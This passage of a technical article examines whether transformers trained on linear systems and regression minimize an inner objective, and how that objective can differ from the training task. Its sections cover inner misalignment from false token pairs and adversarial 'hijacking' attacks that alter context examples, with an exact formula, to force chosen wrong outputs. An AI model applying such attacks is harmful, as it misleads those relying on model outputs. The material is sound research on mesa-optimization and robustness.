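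Retrieval becomes less accurate in high dimensions because close matches become rare. The error of interpolation methods like this generally grows exponentially with the input dimension, whereas the error of well-regularized least squares stays about constant if the context grows in proportion to the dimension. In simulations on the linear systems, von Oswald and colleagues found that retrieval deteriorated as the dimension rose, even with the best $\beta$, while least squares hardly changed. Together with the success of the linear replacement layers, this is good evidence that the high-dimensional networks don't use retrieval. The evidence is weaker for low dimensions, where retrieval works better and the softmax matters more.

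Retrieval seems to be common in large pretrained forecasting models. In *Context parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) tested several of these models on 135 chaotic systems with three to six dimensions. One model, Chronos, often found a stretch of the context that resembled the most recent values and copied what followed it. A simple program that does only this was more accurate than every pretrained model in the comparison. Chaotic systems with few dimensions often return close to earlier states, so copying works well on them. Zhang and Gilpin also link the benefit of a longer context to the fractal dimension of the system's attractor, the set of states it keeps revisiting. In October 2026, Lai and colleagues still called it an open question whether such models learn forecasting strategies that generalize. There is good evidence for the least-squares objective in transformers trained on many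 random linear systems, but we can't assume that every network that predicts time series has this objective.

### When training reaches the gradient step

The experiments don't show under what conditions training finds the constructed solution. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) answered this in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* for one layer of linear attention, trained by gradient flow on noiseless sequences $x_{t+1}=Wx_t$, with consecutive states already paired in each token. They built on *How do Transformers perform In-Context Autoregressive Learning?* (2024), which had identified one gradient step as the optimal rule in a similar setting but had not shown that training reaches it.

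The proof makes three assumptions. First, $W$ is diagonal, with complex entries of absolute value 1, so each coordinate rotates separately. Second, training starts with all the relevant weights at zero except two blocks, which are multiples of the identity. Third, certain mixed moments of the first state's coordinates are zero, which holds, for example, if the coordinates are independent and identically distributed with mean zero and finite moments. Under these assumptions, training converges to a layer that takes exactly one gradient step from zero on $L_t$, with a learning rate of $c/(t-1)$ for some constant $c$.

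This mesa-optimizer can be a poor predictor. Over a long sequence, the step multiplies the correct value of coordinate $j$ by about $c\,x_{1j}^2$, where $x_{1j}$ is that coordinate of the first state. The base objective then chooses $c$ to minimize the average of $(1-c\,x^2)^2x^2$, which gives

$$c=\frac{\mathbb E[x^4]}{\mathbb E[x^6]} .$$

For Gaussian coordinates with variance $\sigma^2$, the step size is $1/(5\sigma^2)$, so the layer predicts on average a fifth of the true value, however long the context. Sequences with large coordinates dominate the squared error, which keeps the step small for all the others.

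One gradient step does much better on regression prompts with Gaussian inputs than on sequences of states, because long regression prompts all have nearly the same covariance. A sequence of states keeps the magnitudes of its first state throughout, so its covariance never approaches the average over sequences. Zheng and colleagues give a necessary and sufficient condition for the learned step to recover the next state under their assumptions, and common distributions of the first state, such as the Gaussian, do not meet it. The condition holds if the first state has a single nonzero coordinate whose size is the same in every sequence, because one learning rate then works for all of them.

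Training can also fail to reach the plain gradient step when every sequence starts from the vector of ones, which violates the moment condition. Zheng and colleagues proved that training still converges to one gradient step if the off-diagonal entries of the two blocks are fixed at zero, but not if all the weights are free. In simulations, the free weights became dense matrices with strong diagonals, which suggests a preconditioned step, so the network may still be descending the same loss in a different way. They also simulated random initial weights, which the theorem doesn't cover. For sequences with Gaussian or single-coordinate starting vectors, the weights kept their diagonal structure and the predictions were no better or worse than before.

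Cole, Zhao and colleagues proved in *In-Context Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems with Transformers* (2025) that linear transformers can match the error of least squares on noisy linear systems if their depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length. A single layer can't learn these systems even from an arbitrarily long context.

In *On Learning Linear Dynamical Systems in Context with Attention Layers*, Vladarean, Zhang and Sra (2026) studied noisy systems that reveal only one number per step. They proved that the best single layer takes one gradient step if it predicts from the last observation alone. When they trained layers on windows of two to four observations, the layer's prediction resembled two steps of the preconditioned conjugate gradient method plus an extra correction term, rather than plain gradient descent. The conjugate gradient method is a faster way to minimize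 the same kind of least-squares loss. They based this interpretation on the pattern of the weights and a few numerical checks, and did not prove optimality.

### Regression prompts and the false pairs

Von Oswald and colleagues trained seven-layer softmax transformers on linear systems, then gave them regression problems without changing their weights. Each prompt had the form $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, with independent Gaussian inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i = W_*x_i$, where $W_*$ was a new orthogonal matrix. The networks had never seen such prompts, but their error eventually fell as the number of examples grew. They could also learn a second task presented after the first.

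The networks were worse at this than a proper regression method because of token binding. In a training sequence, every state really is followed by its image under $W_*$, so binding each token to the one before it is correct. In a regression prompt, this produces the pairs

$$x_1\to y_1,\quad y_1\to x_2,\quad x_2\to y_2,\quad y_2\to x_3,\ \dots$$

The second and fourth pairs are false, because $x_2$ has nothing to do with $y_1$, and $x_3$ has nothing to do with $y_2$. A context of $n$ examples contains $n$ true pairs and $n-1$ false ones. The inner objective becomes

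$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tfrac12\lVert y_i-\Phi x_i\rVert^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\tfrac12\lVert x_{i+1}-\Phi y_i\rVert^2 ,$$

while the task calls for minimizing the first sum alone.

The labels have the same distribution as the inputs, because $W_*$ only rotates or reflects them. With many examples, the true pairs therefore pull $\Phi$ towards $W_*$ as strongly as the false pairs, whose targets are unpredictable, pull it towards zero, so the minimizer approaches $\frac12 W_*$. A network that minimized this objective perfectly would then predict half the correct label, and its squared error would level off at a quarter of the error from always predicting zero.

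False pairs do more harm when there are few examples. A model with more dimensions than pairs can fit the false targets as closely as the true ones, and if it does so without a ridge penalty, its predictions are on average slightly worse than predicting zero. This explains why the transformers' error rises briefly before it starts to fall. Language models sometimes show a similar rise, called early ascent, over their first few examples, and von Oswald and colleagues propose false pairs as one cause. When they ran ordinary least squares on the same mixture of true and false pairs, its error curve was similar to the transformers', including the early rise.

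This is a small, measured case of an inner objective that differs from the task, with the same structure as the maze with red doors. During training, "fit all neighbouring pairs" and "fit the pairs that belong together" are the same objective, and only a new kind of prompt separates them. The networks still optimize competently on the new prompts, but part of what they optimize is irrelevant to the task. Both objectives use squared error and differ in which pairs they fit, so a method for recovering the objective would also have to identify those pairs, much like the learned features in the sine-wave network. Here researchers know the pairs well enough to predict the off-distribution failure, though they compared error curves, not individual predictions.

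Von Oswald and colleagues reduced the gap without retraining the network. They inserted a separator token after each example and tuned only that token's vector on regression problems, which improved the predictions considerably. Adding a prefix of 20 more tuned vectors to the prompt also lowered the error on the early examples.

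## Standard transformers on regression data unlike their training data

So far, researchers have identified complete regression algorithms only inside networks with linear attention. Language models use softmax attention and MLPs, and regression studies of such networks mostly use the GPT-2 architecture. The evidence about these networks' inner objective is almost entirely behavioural. On prompts like those in training, they predict much as least squares or ridge regression does, but a network with a different objective could make the same predictions there. Behavioural tests can therefore distinguish these objectives only on prompts unlike the training data.

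### How far the match extends

Even on prompts like those in training, the algorithm a network matches best depends on its depth. Akyürek and colleagues trained networks of different depths on noiseless problems and compared each with several textbook algorithms. One step of gradient descent best described a one-layer network, though not well. Ridge regression best described networks with two to four layers, and least squares best described those with eight or more. Since the labels had no noise, a ridge penalty could only make predictions worse, so the shallower networks probably didn't learn one. They may just have computed a few gradient steps, which has a similar effect.

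Akyürek and colleagues also used nonlinear probes to decode the weight vector and the product $X^\top y$ from the late layers. Gradient descent, Newton's method and the closed-form solution all use $X^\top y$, so this result is evidence that the transformer performs some kind of regression, but it doesn't favour a particular algorithm.

When von Oswald and colleagues put the softmax back into their one-layer experiment, the match with gradient descent became weaker. The cosine similarity between the sensitivities of the layer and of a gradient step stayed below 1, although one variant came close. A short expansion shows what gets in the way. Suppose a softmax head has the labels as its values and the inner products $\beta x_i^\top x_q$ as its scores. If $\beta$ is small, and we leave out the query's own token, the head returns approximately

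$$\bar y + \frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)^\top x_q ,$$

where $\bar y$ and $\bar x$ are averages over the context. The sum is a gradient step from zero on centred inputs, but the average label $\bar y$ has no place in gradient descent. Subtracting a second head with $-\beta$ in place of $\beta$ cancels it. Even then the approximation holds only while the scores are small, so a softmax layer can imitate the step on a limited range of inputs. (In the next-state predictors, a linear layer could replace any one of the later softmax layers at little cost, but only in high dimensions.)

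Garg and colleagues ran early off-distribution tests on their 12-layer network, which they had trained on noiseless labels in 20 dimensions. In one test they added noise to the labels. Ridge regression is then the best predictor, but a network that minimizes the least-squares loss would apply no ridge penalty. The network's error closely followed that of least squares except near 20 examples. Around that number, $X^\top X$ is nearly singular, which amplifies the noise, so the error of least squares rises before it falls again. The network's error had the same hump. Because few methods produce this hump, it is better evidence that the network minimizes the least-squares loss than agreement on noiseless prompts, where any accurate method gives the right answer.

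The network also did well on inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace. Its squared error, divided by the dimension, was 0.036 with 10 examples and 0.0014 with 20. Any set of more than 10 such inputs is linearly dependent, which was never true of 20 or fewer inputs in training. When the query was orthogonal to every input in the context, the network predicted roughly zero, as the minimum-norm least-squares solution does.

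Other tests went less well. When the variances of the inputs fell off as $1/i^2$ across directions, the network matched least squares up to 10 examples, after which its error stopped improving. Changes of scale also caused trouble. With 40 examples, where least squares has zero error throughout, the network's errors were:

| Factor | Hidden vector scaled | Inputs scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
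| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Both changes multiply the labels by the same factor, so the much larger errors in the last column come from the change in the inputs. A single linear attention layer has the same weakness because its learning rate suits only one input scale. The scale test is therefore evidence against the transformer being an exact least-squares solver, but not against it descending the loss with fixed step sizes.

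### Training on half of the space

Garg and colleagues trained on inputs from the full space and tested on inputs from part of it. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, restricted the training inputs instead. They trained a 12-layer network on noiseless prompts with 20 dimensions and 40 examples, projecting every input onto one random 10-dimensional subspace but leaving the hidden vectors unrestricted. They then tested the network on inputs from that subspace, from the 10 dimensions orthogonal to it, and from the full space.

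Least squares treats all directions alike. Its error reaches zero after 10 examples in either half and after 20 in the full space. The network did well in the training half, but its error was far higher in the orthogonal half and in the full space. When Hill and colleagues mixed the two halves in varying proportions, the error rose gradually with the share of the orthogonal half.

The unfamiliar components of the test inputs affect the network's computation. Hill and colleagues tested this by projecting the inputs onto the training subspace, keeping the original labels, and running least squares on the result. If the network ran least squares on the familiar components and ignored the rest, its errors would match this baseline's, but they differed here too.

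This is unsurprising, because a learned matrix maps each input into the network's activations, and for most of training at least, the loss does not depend on the part of this matrix that handles the orthogonal half. The training inputs have no components there. The values in that part are therefore more or less accidental, and an input from that half produces activations that the later layers were never trained to handle. The experiment rules out a least-squares solver that works on any input, but the network could still have a least-squares objective on learned features, like the one in the sine-wave network, if those features are meaningless outside the training subspace.

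Hill and colleagues also argue that the network falls short of least squares on familiar prompts, since least squares has an error several orders of magnitude lower once the context determines the answer. The gap is real but is weak evidence about the objective. On noiseless data, only the computer's rounding limits the error of exact least squares, so every approximate method has an error orders of magnitude higher, including the ridge baseline in the same experiment. With 40 examples in 20 dimensions, ridge regression with a penalty of about a third would have an expected error of 0.0006, the same as Garg's network. A network that takes a finite number of good steps towards the minimum would also fall short.

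In a second version of the experiment, the inputs covered the full space and the hidden vectors came from a 10-dimensional subspace. The results were nearly the same. The network predicted well for hidden vectors from the training subspace and poorly for those orthogonal to it. Networks trained on subspaces of 5 and 15 dimensions failed in the same way.

### A signature of unfamiliar prompts

Hill and colleagues found that the failures are visible in the network's activations. For each prompt, they collected the activations just before the final readout, one vector per input, and used a singular value decomposition of the resulting matrix to find the directions in which the activations vary most. On prompts from the training subspace, two directions dominated, and they were nearly the same for every prompt. On prompts from the orthogonal half, the variation spread over more directions, which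 changed from prompt to prompt.

This stable pair of directions, which they call a spectral signature, can be used to detect prompts unlike the training data. They took reference directions from 20 pooled prompts, measured how closely the two leading directions of other training-like prompts agreed with them, and fitted a Gaussian to the results. Its 95% region contained 94% of new prompts from the training subspace but only 19% of prompts from the orthogonal half. For a second network, trained on the full space, the figures were 91% and 93%, as expected if the method detects unfamiliar prompts and not the subspace itself.

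The signature is also related to the predictions. On familiar prompts, the two leading directions contained about 90% of the squared length of the readout vector (the weights that turn the activations into a number), compared with 35% on prompts from the orthogonal half. When Hill and colleagues kept only the two reference directions, the mean squared change in the predictions was 0.195, about 2% of the labels' variance.

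They report a clear correlation between the strength of the signature and the error on a prompt. However, they computed it over familiar and unfamiliar prompts together. If the two groups differ in both quantities, pooling them would produce such a correlation even if the signature were unrelated to error within each group. The correlation is good evidence that the signature detects this shift, but weak evidence about the objective, since a network might represent unfamiliar prompts differently while still minimizing the same loss.

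### Attacks that work on one algorithm and not another

Random test prompts may miss the prompts on which two algorithms disagree most. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) searched for such prompts with hijacking attacks, in which an adversary changes a few examples in the context to force a particular wrong prediction $y_{\text{bad}}$. If two systems run the same algorithm, an attack on one should also produce $y_{\text{bad}}$ in the other.

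For one trained layer of linear attention, the attack has a formula. The prediction is a sum over examples, so changing the label of the first example to

$$y_{\text{adv}} = \frac{M\,y_{\text{bad}} - \sum_{i=2}^{M} y_i\, x_i^\top \Gamma^{-1} x_q}{x_1^\top \Gamma^{-1} x_q}$$

gives exactly the desired output, where $M$ is the number of examples and $\Gamma^{-1}$ the layer's preconditioner. Anwar and colleagues proved that an adversary can always do this, at every point in training. A single outlier is enough because the layer has no means of recognizing one.

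The GPT-2-style networks had 2 to 16 layers, or 1.7 to 12.7 million parameters, and the regression problems had 20 dimensions and 40 examples. Each attack set the chosen examples to zero, then adjusted them with 100 steps of gradient descent to move the network's prediction towards the target. Changing a single input was usually enough to hijack an 8-layer network, while attacks on labels generally had to change several.

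Anwar and colleagues then tested whether attacks on three inputs transfer between networks that differ only in their random seed, averaging over 1,000 prompts. The attacks transferred well between networks with 3 or 6 layers and progressively worse between deeper ones. Attacks on small networks also worked poorly on large ones. The deep networks were about equally accurate on ordinary prompts, so accuracy on those prompts does not determine what a network computes on others. The trend with depth is somewhat uncertain, because they note that the 16-layer network behaved anomalously throughout and the 2- and 12-layer networks sometimes did.

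Attacks built from the formula made trained linear layers predict almost exactly the target value. The same attacks caused large errors in GPT-2-style networks of every depth tested, but the predictions missed the target. Anwar and colleagues conclude that these networks don't take a single gradient step. The networks' accuracy had already ruled this out, because the best single step leaves about a third of the label variance unexplained with 40 examples in 20 dimensions, and the networks leave less.

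The comparison with least squares is more informative. Anwar and colleagues chose the target as

$$y_{\text{bad}} = (1-\alpha)\,w^\top x_q + \alpha\, w_\perp^\top x_q ,$$

where $w_\perp$ is orthogonal to the true vector $w$, so that a larger $\alpha$ asks for a stranger prediction. As $\alpha$ grew, the predictions of transformers and least squares on the attacked prompts drifted apart. They differed more when the attack had targeted the transformer than when it had targeted least squares. The transformers therefore seem to have weak points of their own in addition to those of least squares.

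When an attack on one system fails to transfer to another, the two compute different functions, but they may still have the same objective. In the earlier example, with the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, a query at 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, one gradient step predicts 1.5. An adversary can force a prediction of 10 by changing the second label to 32.3, but least squares predicts 40 on the altered prompt. The attack fails to transfer even though both procedures reduce the same least-squares loss, and they would disagree less if the gradient method took more steps. Anwar and colleagues leave open whether their networks run different algorithms or differently tuned versions of one.

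They also tried adversarial training, continuing to train a network for 100,000 steps on prompts with up to three altered examples each. The network then resisted attacks on as many as seven examples, and when the attacks were on inputs, it lost little accuracy on clean prompts. Least squares has no such resistance, so what these networks compute on attacked prompts is no longer close to the least-squares minimum, even though only the training data had changed.

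### Averaging over the training tasks

The adversarial training result fits a broader account in which the training tasks determine how a network weighs the examples in its context. A Bayesian statistician starts with a prior, a probability distribution over hidden vectors, and updates it on the examples. Predicting with the mean of this updated distribution, called the posterior mean, gives the lowest expected squared error. A network that minimizes the base objective perfectly must therefore predict with the posterior mean for its own training distribution.

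Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used this to separate two kinds of learner. They drew a fixed list of $M$ hidden vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$ from a standard Gaussian and built every training prompt from one of them, with fresh inputs and label noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For such training data, the optimal estimate after $k$ examples is

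$$\hat w_{\text{list}} = \sum_{m=1}^M \pi_m\, w^{(m)},\qquad \pi_m = \frac{\exp\left(-E_m/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{l}\exp\left(-E_l/2\sigma^2\right)},\qquad E_m = \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(y_j - w^{(m)\top}x_j\right)^2 .$$

When the hidden vectors come from a list, the optimal estimate averages over the listed vectors and gives most weight to those that fit the context. If the hidden vectors came from the whole Gaussian instead, the optimal estimate would be ridge regression with penalty $\sigma^2$.

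Suppose the list contains only the one-dimensional weights 2 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the context has one example, with input 1 and label 0.8. The squared errors are 1.44 for the weight 2 and 3.24 for the weight −1, so the two weights get shares of about 97% and 3% in the average, which is 1.92. Ridge regression estimates 0.64. If the true weight is 0.8, the ridge estimate approaches 0.8 as examples are added, while the average over the list approaches 2.

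Both estimates use the squared error on the context and differ only in their set of candidates. The averaging formula fits the 2019 definition of an optimizer better than the ridge formula does, because a network that literally carried out the averaging would score stored candidates with an explicit least-squares loss and favour the best ones. The ridge formula can be evaluated without scoring anything.

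Raventós and colleagues mainly used an 8-layer network, on regression tasks with 8 dimensions and up to 16 examples. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network predicted like the formula that averages over the training tasks, so it was accurate on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more training tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and it did far better on new tasks than the averaging formula would.

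To find out where training leads in the long run, they increased the number of prompts per task. Below a threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), more training data brought the network closer to the average over the list. Above it, more data from the same list brought the network closer to ridge regression. The result was the same whether they enlarged the batches or trained for longer.

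For any finite list, the averaging formula has the lowest training loss, so a network above the threshold learns to solve new tasks by failing to minimize its base objective fully. Its implied prior includes vectors that never occurred in training. The base objective alone therefore doesn't determine which estimate a network adopts. Raventós and colleagues found that weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, lowered the threshold, while more layers or wider embeddings raised it, presumably because a larger network can store a longer list. The threshold also rose with the dimension of the tasks.

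### From ridge regression to a memorized list

A network below the threshold may still approach ridge regression during training before it memorizes its list of tasks. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studied this in two-layer networks of 2.65 million parameters, again with 8 dimensions and 16 examples. The lists ranged from a single task to $2^{15}$, and each longer list contained all the shorter ones. For lists of intermediate length, the error on new tasks first fell as the network approached ridge regression, then rose as it specialized in its training tasks.

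To follow this development, they recorded each network's predictions at many points in training, using the same 512 sequences from the one task that every list contained. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to the predictions of all the networks together. The second direction correlated with the difference between ridge regression and the average over the list, although the analysis had used neither formula. On a plot of the first two directions, the paths of networks with intermediate lists curved towards ridge regression before turning towards the average over their own list. The two directions explain only 27.5% of the variance, so the plot leaves out much of what changed.

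Carroll and colleagues explain the detour as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity. In the Bayesian theory of model selection that they draw on, a solution with loss $\ell$ and complexity $c$ has, after $n$ samples, a cost of roughly

$$n\,\ell + c\,\log n .$$

Ridge regression is simple, but on a finite list of tasks it is slightly less accurate than the average over the list, which requires the network to store every task. When $n$ is small, the complexity term favours ridge regression. As $n$ grows, the loss term grows faster than the complexity term, and eventually the memorized list has the lower total. A longer list delays the switch because there is more to store and because the average over a long list is closer to ridge regression, so memorizing improves accuracy less.

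They tested the explanation with the local learning coefficient, an estimate of $c$ that reflects how little the weights can vary before the loss rises, and report that the measurements support it. The formula describes Bayesian updating, though, so applying it to networks trained by gradient methods is an analogy. In practice, a network's objective can change between two checkpoints of the same training run, and the change can't be detected from the training loss, which only improves.

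Evidence from a related task suggests that such a switch can replace one mechanism with another. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on a finite set of Markov chains, random sequences in which each state depends only on the one before. They removed connections one at a time to find which were necessary for the predictions. Networks that generalized to new chains used an induction head, while those that memorized the training chains used a different circuit, which summarizes the sequence, identifies the chain and retrieves its stored probabilities.

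Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of chains. Below the lower one, the network memorizes without first reaching the best general solution. Between the two, it generalizes for a while and then memorizes. Above the upper one, it appears to keep generalizing indefinitely, because it can't reliably store and retrieve so many chains. No one has traced the corresponding circuits in the regression networks, so we don't know whether they also switch mechanisms.

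### No least-squares objective, or one with a learned prior

The failures allow two readings. Hill and colleagues take them to show that the networks don't implement least squares or any similar regression rule, and that their abilities depend on the training data in a way no such rule can explain. The Bayesian account suggests that the networks do have a least-squares objective, but with an additional term that comes from training. For hidden vectors with prior density $p(w)$, that objective would be

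$$J(w) = \sum_{i=1}^N\left(w^\top x_i-y_i\right)^2 - 2\sigma^2\log p(w) .$$

With a Gaussian prior, the last term is a ridge penalty, and the minimizer of $J$ is the posterior mean. With other priors, the minimizer and the posterior mean can differ, as they do when tasks are drawn from a list, but $p(w)$ still determines which vectors the network treats as plausible.

This second reading explains the failures that come from unfamiliar hidden vectors. If every vector in training lay in a 10-dimensional subspace, $p(w)$ is zero elsewhere, and the best predictor for the training data always estimates a vector inside the subspace, even when the true vector lies outside it. Hill and colleagues' weight experiment fits this pattern. When they fitted a weight vector to the network's predictions, its average length was 0.35 inside the training subspace and 0.04 outside. (A typical training vector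 has a length of about 3, so the absolute values are hard to interpret.) The network's error also levelled off after about as many examples as the training subspace has dimensions, whereas least squares on the full space needs 20. A network with the plain least-squares objective could not have used the restriction to the subspace.

Garg and colleagues found the same kind of adaptation with sparse tasks, in which only 3 of the hidden vector's 20 entries were nonzero. Given 10 examples, a network trained on these tasks had a normalized error of 0.09, close to the 0.08 of Lasso, a standard regression method for sparse vectors. The shortest least-squares solution would have an expected error of 0.5. Label noise has a similar effect. When Hill and colleagues trained a network on noisy labels and tested it on clean ones, it performed about as well as ridge regression and worse than a network trained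 without noise.

A learned prior over $w$ can't explain the failures with unfamiliar inputs, however. $J$ contains no assumption about where the inputs come from, so an exact minimizer would correctly handle inputs from the orthogonal half, or inputs three times as large. If the network's objective is $J$, then its procedure for minimizing $J$ must break down on such inputs. This is plausible for changes of scale, since linear networks with a known least-squares objective break down in the same way. Hill and colleagues also found that training on inputs at three different scales greatly reduced the problem, which would be consistent with a procedure that learned to adjust its steps. For the orthogonal half, the untrained part of the input matrix could cause the breakdown. We also need an explanation other than $J$ for why attacks on one deep network often fail on another with a different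 random seed, since deep networks trained on the same distribution should share the same $J$.

With enough such excuses, the second reading could be made to fit any result. It is also less of a discovery than it looks, because every network that minimizes a squared-error base objective predicts with some posterior mean, and the squared errors in $J$ come from the Gaussian noise that researchers added to the labels. A lookup table with perfect training loss would fit the same description. In the 2019 terminology, $J$ is well supported as a behavioural objective on the training distribution, but that evidence doesn't show that $J$ is the inner objective.

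Evidence from inside the network could distinguish between the readings. If a network minimizes $J$, we might find a candidate vector whose score improves from layer to layer on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. We might also find that changing the training tasks alters the part of the network that represents the prior but not the part that fits the examples. The separate circuits in the Markov chain networks are a reason to doubt this second possibility. For now, the claim that standard transformers minimize plain least squares is too strong, but tests of their predictions can't establish that they have no such objective.

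## Attention layers with the inner objective written in by hand

Researchers don't have to infer a network's inner objective if its designer built the optimizer into the architecture. The designer puts a small model inside a layer, and a fixed rule updates this model's fast weights to reduce a chosen loss as the network processes a sequence. Several large language models released since 2025 contain such layers, and experiments on related networks show how much of a network's behaviour the chosen loss explains.

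### Ridge regression at every token

In their 2023 study of dynamical systems, von Oswald and colleagues designed a layer that does exactly what they thought trained transformers do approximately. Their mesa-layer computes a key, a value and a query for every token, as ordinary attention does. At position $t$, each head then finds

$$\Phi_t = \arg\min_\Phi\; \frac12\sum_{i=1}^{t}\lVert v_i-\Phi k_i\rVert^2+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2$$

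and outputs $\Phi_t q_t$. This is ridge regression with the keys as inputs, the values as labels and the query as the new input. The solution is

$$\Phi_t=\left(\sum_{i=1}^t v_ik_i^\top\right)R_t,\qquad R_t=\left(\sum_{i=1}^t k_ik_i^\top+\tfrac1\lambda I\right)^{-1}.$$

Inverting a matrix afresh at every token would be expensive. Each token adds only a single product $k_tk_t^\top$ to the matrix, however, and a standard identity, the Sherman–Morrison formula, gives the new inverse from the old one:

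$$R_t=R_{t-1}-\frac{R_{t-1}k_tk_t^\top R_{t-1}}{1+k_t^\top R_{t-1}k_t},\qquad R_0=\lambda I .$$

For the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ with $\lambda=1$, $R_t$ goes from 1 to 0.5 and then to 1/6. The fitted weight is 1 after the first pair and 1.67 after the second. The penalty keeps the weight below the true value of 2. With $\lambda=100$, the weight after both pairs would be 1.996. If $\lambda$ is very small, $R_t$ stays close to $\lambda I$ and the layer behaves like linear attention, up to a change of scale.

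The recursive update has to run one token at a time, which wastes most of the capacity of modern chips during training. It also becomes numerically unstable when the layer forgets old tokens. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) solves both problems. At each new token, its layer multiplies the weight of every earlier example in the loss by a factor between 0 and 1, which the network computes from that token. The layer keeps two running sums, $G_t$ for the products $v_ik_i^\top$ and $H_t$ for $k_ik_i^\top$. To produce an output, it solves $(H_t+\Lambda)x=q_t$, where $\Lambda$ holds the learned penalties, with up to 30 steps of the conjugate gradient method and returns $G_tx$. With no solver steps, $x$ is $q_t$ and the layer is gated linear attention, which is linear attention with forgetting.

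The MesaNet experiments compared models with a billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens of text, that differed only in the type of layer that mixes information between tokens. Language models are usually measured by perplexity, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the words that actually follow. On held-out text, MesaNet's perplexity was 10.83, compared with 10.89 for Gated DeltaNet, the best earlier recurrent design, and 10.99 for gated linear attention. Averaged over six text collections, MesaNet matched a transformer, but it predicted better early in a sequence and worse later on. It did worse than the transformer on tests that require finding a fact in the prompt, with 41.8% correct against 52.3%, and better at unscrambling words when the prompt contained 100 examples, with 10.1% against 7.0%.

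Forgetting seems to matter more than solving the regression exactly. In models of around 400 million parameters, the 2023 version of the layer, which could not train with forgetting, had a perplexity about 3.2 points higher than MesaNet's. Gated DeltaNet, which forgets but takes only one gradient step per token, came within 0.06 points of MesaNet. So language modeling benefits from a loss that gives old examples less weight, and minimizing that loss approximately provides most of the benefit.

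### The delta rule

The layers in released language models mostly use this cheaper method. Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Switching Linear Attention*, describe it as stochastic gradient descent on a regression problem that grows with every token. When the pair $(k_t,v_t)$ arrives, the layer computes the error of its current prediction, $e_t=v_t-W_{t-1}k_t$, and takes one gradient step on half the squared error for that pair alone:

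$$W_t=W_{t-1}+\beta_t\,e_t\,k_t^\top .$$

This is the delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960. DeltaNet is the layer built on it. Multiplying both sides by $k_t$ gives the error that remains after the step:

$$v_t-W_tk_t=(1-\beta_t\lVert k_t\rVert^2)\,e_t .$$

With a key of length 1 and a step size of 1, the layer fits the newest pair exactly, whatever it stored before. Linear attention leaves out the subtraction and adds $\beta_tv_tk_t^\top$, which is a step on the dot-product objective.

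The losses differ most clearly when the context contradicts itself. Suppose the key 1 first comes with the value 2 and later with the value 4. If we query the layer with the same key, it returns:

| Rule | After the first pair | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, step size 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Delta rule, step size 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Delta rule, step size 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Least squares over all pairs, no penalty | 2 | 3 |
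| The same, with the older pair at half weight | 2 | 3.33 |

Linear attention adds the two values, the delta rule moves towards the newer one, and least squares averages them. All but the first row come from squared error, so what the layer does with a correction must also depend on which pairs the loss includes, how much weight each pair gets, and how far the layer moves towards the minimum.

Hu simulated such a correction with noisy copies of a 128-dimensional key. At step size 1 and moderate noise, the delta rule's output was closer to the new value than to the old one, by 0.74 in cosine similarity. Linear attention's output was equally similar to both. The delta rule's advantage shrinks with smaller steps, because the number of repetitions needed to replace an old value grows roughly as one over the step size.

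### Test-time training and a slot for the loss

A test-time-training (TTT) layer can use any small model $f_W$ as its memory, not just a matrix, and takes gradient steps on $\frac12\lVert f_W(k_t)-v_t\rVert^2$ as the tokens arrive. *ParaTTT* (2026) describes how the main versions relate. With a linear model, TTT reduces to the delta rule. TTT-MLP uses a two-layer network. Exact updates to such a network can't run in parallel, so TTT-MLP computes all the gradients in a block of tokens at the block's starting weights. Titans adds momentum and weight decay. LaCT uses blocks of thousands of tokens and handles local context with a separate branch of ordinary attention.

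Behrouz and colleagues' Miras framework describes each of these layers by four choices: the form of the memory, the loss, the penalty for departing from what the memory already holds, and the algorithm that minimizes the loss. Almost all the existing models they classified use either the dot-product objective, like linear attention and Mamba, or squared error, like DeltaNet and Titans.

They then use other losses as the inner objective. Their model Moneta raises errors to a power other than two. Yaad uses the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so that a single outlier can't overwrite the memory. For example, with a weight of 0, a key of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a Huber threshold of 5, a target of 1 moves the weight by 0.1 under either squared error or Huber loss. A target of 100 moves it by 10 under squared error but only by 0.5 under Huber loss.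 They also propose a loss that guards against shifts in the values. It is the squared error under the worst shift of size up to $\Delta$, so an error of length $e$ gives a loss of $\frac12(e+\Delta)^2$. Memora, their third model, keeps squared error and changes the penalty for departing from the old memory.

Lee and colleagues replaced squared error with the likelihood of a mixture of linear regressions. The layer holds several memories and scales each one's delta-rule step by the estimated probability that that memory produced the new value. The memories can then specialize in different contexts.

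Miras also lists the ordinary transformer under squared error. The weighted average that softmax attention returns is the vector $c$ that minimizes $\sum_i a_i\lVert v_i-c\rVert^2$. Every weighted average minimizes such a sum, even if its weights are useless, so this classification doesn't explain why the layer computes this particular average. In DeltaNet, by contrast, the prediction error is an actual term in the update, so researchers can remove it and observe the effect.

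### Language models that contain these layers

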